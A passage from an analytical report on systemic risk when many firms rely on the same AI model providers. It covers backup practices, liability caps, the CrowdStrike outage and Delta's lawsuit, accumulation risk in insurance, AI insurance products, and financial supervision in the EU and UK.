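Trout and colleagues write that "most application developers maintain hot backups with different providers". A hot backup is a substitute that is already running or ready to take over immediately. They give no figure or source for the claim, though it is one of their two reasons for thinking that a failure at one provider would not take down every application.

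No published survey measures hot backups directly. The closest evidence comes from Kim's code records, Datadog's usage records and two surveys of executives. *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, covers 1,000 executives worldwide, surveyed between February and April 2026. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) covers 542 American executives, surveyed for the automation company Zapier. IBM and Zapier both sell products that make switching easier, so they have an interest in showing that switching is hard.

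| Source | Signs of a possible backup | Signs of readiness to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | 16% of replacements that named a new model added a second provider | 3% of replacements were in code that already used a gateway or similar layer |
| Datadog | More than 70% of organisations use three or more models | Not measured |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | About 73% use at least two AI vendors | 57% would need major changes or a complete rebuild to replace a core model |
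| Flanigan | 44% use several vendors to spread risk | 6% could lose their main vendor without interruption |

Companies commonly use several models or vendors, but most of this use probably doesn't provide backup. A company may use a cheap model to sort emails and an expensive one to write code, and lose one of those jobs if either provider fails. When IBM ranked the reasons for having several vendors, deliberately reducing risk came last, behind causes such as separate departments making their own choices.

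Executives may also overestimate how easily they could switch vendors. In Zapier's survey, 89% thought they could do so within four weeks, but 58% of those who had tried said the move failed or took much more effort than expected. Even four weeks would be too slow for an outage. Recovery plans also get little testing. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of more than 300 IT decision-makers were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% tested those plans monthly. The backup company Keepit ran that survey, which asked about recovery in general rather than switching providers.

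Trout and colleagues may have meant only companies that sell AI applications, which have more reason to prepare than a retailer that uses a chatbot. The surveys mostly cover these companies' customers. Kim's data includes developers, but many of the projects are small and some are no longer in use. The claim could be true of large AI application companies, but the evidence suggests it is false for businesses that use AI in general.

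### Which defence helps with which event

An insurer that can afford only one of these measures should choose it by the event it fears most.

| Defence | The service stops | The model answers differently | The provider withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Limits outages caused by updates, but not by overload | Helps if the provider measures the behaviour that changed | No help against a sudden order |
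| Rollback | Works if the supplier can still reach the affected systems | Restores the old behaviour, but not past decisions | No help if an order forbids the old version |
| Pinning | No help | Keeps out new model versions, but not serving faults | No help, because the pinned version disappears |
| Compatibility gate | Helps choose and test a backup in advance | Blocks a bad version if the old one remains; otherwise gives a warning | Shows whether a replacement is ready |
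| Failover to another provider | Works if the backup is independent, tested and has room | Helps only if the customer's own tests detect the change | Works if the withdrawal does not cover the backup |

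## Insurance, liability and supervision of shared providers

A supplier that pays for testing, staged release and spare capacity may save very little by doing so. Suppose a provider charges 1,000 insurers $100,000 a year each, and its contracts cap its liability to each at one year's fees. Each year there is a 2% chance of a fault that costs every insurer $2 million. The expected loss is $40 million a year, of which the provider bears $2 million and the insurers $38 million.

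Better testing that halved the chance of the fault would prevent $20 million in expected losses a year but save the provider only $1 million in compensation. If the testing costs $5 million a year, the provider loses money on it unless the fault would also cost the provider at least $400 million in lost business, which is four years' fees from all 1,000 insurers.

CrowdStrike's own costs after the July 2024 crash were small compared with its customers' losses. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, lists related expenses of $60.1 million and $117.7 million, after insurance, for the two financial years to January 2026, and the company reported another $18.1 million for the following quarter. The total of $196 million is less than 4% of the $5.4 billion in losses that Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500 alone, though it excludes the "commitment packages" that CrowdStrike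 offered customers. The crash doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to CrowdStrike's business either, since the company raised its full-year financial forecast when it reported results for the quarter to July 2026.

Customers can't easily fix this by bargaining, because none of them knows how many others depend on the same supplier. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that individual firms can neither see such a shared dependency nor remove it through their own controls.

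Liability caps help a provider serve customers without knowing whether they use its model to write birthday cards or to approve payments. Without a cap, it would have to charge everyone for the riskiest uses or turn some customers away. The customer also usually knows better how much harm a failure would do, and can arrange a backup. But only the provider can test its releases and roll them out in stages, and a cap gives it less reason to do so.

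### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is seeking far more from CrowdStrike than CrowdStrike says it owes. Delta puts its loss from the computer crash at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to 2LT International News. In October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court for breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass (using a computer without authority), fraud and other wrongs.

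CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the court either to find Delta's case weak or to limit damages to a few million dollars. A payment of $5 million would cover 1% of Delta's net loss. American courts often refuse to apply a contractual cap on damages to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, so Delta has good reason to try to prove more than a breach of contract.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue its lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the outage, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Gizmodo quotes her citing Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have exposed the fault. The allegation is plausible because the file could crash any Windows machine with a recent sensor. She also let Delta pursue its trespass claim, although CrowdStrike had argued that its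 subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's computers, according to ch-aviation.

The judge had to decide only whether Delta might win if its allegations were true, so the ruling does not mean that CrowdStrike was negligent. Accounts differ on how much of the case survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, and suggested that the contract would cap any damages. But ch-aviation reports that the whole case could proceed except two claims that Delta had withdrawn. CrowdStrike says only that the judge granted its motion to dismiss in part.

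Even if Delta wins, the two sides will still disagree about how much of the loss CrowdStrike caused. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and its refusal of help. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, while United Airlines cancelled just over 1,600, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). United's insured loss of $113.7 million and Delta's net loss both work out at about $71,000 per cancelled flight. Delta therefore lost more mainly because it cancelled more flights, which fits CrowdStrike's argument but does not establish why Delta recovered more slowly.

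Delta and CrowdStrike were still exchanging evidence in Delta's lawsuit over the crash when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026. CrowdStrike listed no other active lawsuit over the crash, but said that other customers had made claims. According to CrowdStrike's announcement at the time, a federal court dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025 because federal law overrides state claims about airline services. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in May 2026. A shareholders' suit ended in January 2026.

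Customers with small losses rarely sue, because a lawsuit can cost more than they would recover. Their insurers may be able to sue for many of them together. Gross (2026) reports in *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* that Delaware's Supreme Court let insurers seek their policyholders' losses from the software company Blackbaud after a ransomware attack. The insurers sued for breach of contract, so a liability cap in the supplier's contract could still limit what insurers recover in a similar suit over a faulty update.

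### What model providers' contracts cover

Some suppliers compensate customers for outages with service credits, which reduce a later bill. If an insurer pays $10,000 a month for a model that processes claims and receives a 10% credit, it gets $1,000 whether the outage delayed 10 claims or 10,000. If the credit is tied to availability, the insurer gets nothing when the model responds on time but gets more claims wrong.

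Anthropic's commercial terms of May 2026 excluded liability for customers' losses when it suspended access. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let customers leave if an update materially reduced functionality, but leaving does not compensate them for claims already decided wrongly.

Providers accept some liability for what their models produce. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud offer indemnities, which are promises to cover certain costs if someone sues a customer over a model's output, for example for copyright infringement. The paper calls these indemnities narrow, because providers will not accept open-ended liability for every product built on their models.

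### Accumulation risk

Customers can insure against losses that the supplier won't cover, but the insurer then faces accumulation risk, the danger that one event triggers claims on many policies.

Suppose a company sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of paying out $1 million for a model failure. If the failures are independent, $20 million covers the claims in all but the worst year in 500. If every policy depends on the same model, the company needs $1 billion. The table assumes that investors want 8% a year on the money the company holds beyond expected claims.

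| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed for a very bad year | $20 million | $1,000 million |
| Yearly cost of the extra money | $0.8 million | $79.2 million |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $10,800 | $89,200 |

Few customers would pay $89,200 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000.

One customer's loss can also fall on many insurers. United had up to $200 million of cyber cover above the first $50 million of any loss, divided into layers among several insurers. United says seven of them paid for the CrowdStrike crash, and in July 2026 it sued an eighth, Homesite, for $5 million. United and Homesite disagree about $20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels and other costs for stranded passengers. Homesite says other parties have already compensated United in full, according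 to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Any of these insurers that also covered banks or hospitals could have faced more claims from the same faulty file.

A storm also triggers many policies, but it damages one region. A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, can balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan, but a faulty model update can reach customers in both places within minutes. Leung and colleagues add that a storm comes from outside the insured businesses and has a measurable strength, while a model fault has no obvious scale of severity. They rate risks against six traditional tests of whether private companies can insure a risk.

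| Test | A chatbot invents a fact | A widely shared model fails |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is random | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Not met |
| The maximum loss has a limit | Met | Not met |
| Customers can afford the premium | Met | Not met |
| The insured has no intent or incentive to cause it | Met | Met |

The fourth rating for a shared model is too pessimistic for an individual insurer, which can cap its total exposure by limiting the payout on each policy and the number of policies it sells. Customers then bear the rest of the loss. The second version of the paper, which names the forced withdrawal of a model as one possible trigger, is dated 12 June 2026, the same day as the US order against Fable 5.

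Past claims are a poor guide to future ones because models change quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a premium based on last year's claims reflects agents that few people still use. But they also note that insurers of nuclear plants were estimating accident risks accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data, partly because they sent engineers to inspect the plants. Insurers could examine AI providers similarly if the providers gave them access.

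### Current products and exclusions

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions on the market in May 2026. They found no product that covered the combined losses of many customers when one provider fails. It was unclear whether standard cyber policies and two specialist products covered a single customer's loss from such a failure.

| Product or exclusion | Public description as of May 2026 |
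|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Backs a guarantee of an AI system's performance that the insured company gives its customers |
| Armilla AI Liability | Covers model errors and agent failures, up to $25 million |
| AIUC AI Liability | Covers agents that invent facts, leak data or infringe intellectual property, up to $50 million |
| Verisk CG 40 47 and related forms | Standard wording that US insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies |
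| W. R. Berkley PC 51380 | Broad AI exclusion for policies such as directors' and professional liability |

These descriptions come from marketing, regulatory filings and the trade press rather than signed contracts, which may be narrower. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but Leung and colleagues found no cases caused by it in a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents. The risk may be small, or few customers may notice when a model gets slightly worse.

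Munich Re limits its exposure by capping each guarantee and requiring regular reports, so it can notice early if many AI systems begin to underperform. According to Trout and colleagues, AI insurers generally manage accumulation risk by keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding large outages at model providers. The researchers recommend keeping these exclusions for now, but believe companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers pool data and jointly study shared failures. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance.

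Insurers could also pass the risk to investors through a catastrophe bond. Investors would earn interest but lose their money if a defined event occurred, such as an eight-hour outage at a named provider. However, an outage on a Sunday night might trigger the bond even if it cost customers little, while a silent regression could cause large losses without triggering it. Leung and colleagues say no such bond exists for AI because nobody has agreed on a suitable trigger.

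A government could promise to cover losses above a certain level, as the United States does for terrorism. Leung and colleagues think this option could absorb the largest loss but is also the most likely to make companies careless. They expect private arrangements to come first, such as groups of similar businesses that insure one another.

### When insurers use the same models

An insurance company may depend on the same model as its policyholders. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes how a language model could read claim notes and detect a worsening injury before the payments rise. It also warns that if many insurers reuse the same models, they will come to depend on shared predictions and providers. If an upstream change made a shared model miss worsening injuries, they might all set aside too little money at once. They might not find out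 for years, because some injury claims take that long to settle. The same change could also cause losses for policyholders that depend on the model.

Some pricing models use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image. A new version of the embedding model may produce a list of the same length whose numbers mean something different. The pricing model would accept the new list and calculate wrong premiums. Blier-Wong advises insurers to record the model version and test results, and to leave the pricing model unchanged only if the new numbers have the same meaning and format.

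### Supervision in the EU and UK

Financial supervisors can deal with shared suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and check their suppliers. It also places technology suppliers under EU oversight if the authorities designate them as critical.

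A 2023 UK law lets the Treasury designate critical third parties, suppliers whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators published rules for them in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators still expected major AI and cloud providers to be designated. Designating a cloud company would not necessarily bring in the developers of the models it hosts. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, for example, the supervisor would then oversee Amazon, which runs the machines, but not Anthropic, which develops the model.

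According to Shelby, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, identified concentration among suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk in April 2025. A survey published in November 2024 had found that about three-quarters of UK financial firms used AI, and that foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models, accounted for about a sixth of the uses.

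Shelby's "AI resilience gap" lies between rules on trustworthy AI, such as the EU's AI Act, and rules on operational resilience. The first deal with whether a system is safe, fair and accurate, and the second with whether a service can continue when something fails. A bank could satisfy the rules on trustworthy AI with a well-documented model and still have no way to approve loans if the provider withdrew it.

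UK resilience rules require firms to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption they can accept, for each important service. Firms usually express it as a length of time, so a model that answers every request but makes worse decisions never exceeds it. Shelby proposes adding a limit on errors, with regular tests to detect when the service exceeds that limit.

Shelby also asks firms to sort their uses of AI by importance and by how easily they could replace the model. The insurer's claims agent is important but replaceable as long as enough human adjusters remain. If the insurer lays them off, or they lose the skill to work without the agent, it no longer has a working backup. Shelby illustrates the method with invented examples and has not tested it at a real firm. He concedes that errors are harder to monitor when a model runs behind a provider's API and may change without notice.

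The AI Act also regulates providers directly, but it selects models by a different measure. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that the Act presumes a model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The paper objects that this can miss a smaller model on which much critical infrastructure depends. The EU's Digital Services Act instead selects online platforms by reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reach is more relevant to shared failure but still a rough measure, because a model with few direct users might process payments for several banks.

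### Designating or limiting shared providers

The main argument for designating a provider for supervision is that neither its contracts nor its customers give it enough reason to prevent shared losses. A supervisor could require staged releases and proof that rollback works, and collect incident reports that no single customer can demand. It could go further and limit how much of a sector relies on one provider.

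Limiting how much of a sector one provider can serve would make it less likely that the whole sector stops at once, but it could increase average downtime. Suppose a provider that fails on 1% of days handles all of a sector's claims, and a new rule moves half of them to a provider that fails on 2% of days. If the two fail independently, the whole sector stops on only 0.02% of days, down from 1%, but average downtime rises from 1% to 1.5%. The rule would prevent fewer sector-wide outages if both providers rented the same data centre.

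Designation could entrench large firms. Banks may treat supervision as a sign of safety and avoid any provider without it, and a smaller provider that became important enough to be designated would have less revenue to cover the cost. However, the direct costs of designation fall on providers that are already big, which gives smaller ones a slight advantage.

Supervision could also slow repairs. If a provider needed approval before every change, a bug like the one that degraded image reading in GPT-6 Sol would remain while officials studied the fix. Supervisors could avoid most of this delay by setting general rules for releases and reviewing urgent fixes afterwards.

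Supervisors' limited knowledge is harder to overcome. A provider knows far more about its models and servers than any official, and an official who approves a bad release plan could impose the same mistake on every customer. Financial supervisors also see only part of the problem, since they don't oversee hospitals or airlines, which the CrowdStrike crash badly disrupted.

Supervisors could start by counting how many firms rely on each provider, which no single customer can do. DORA already requires financial firms to keep an inventory of their technology dependencies, and supervisors could combine these inventories. The count would be too low at first, because firms often buy software without recording which AI model it uses.
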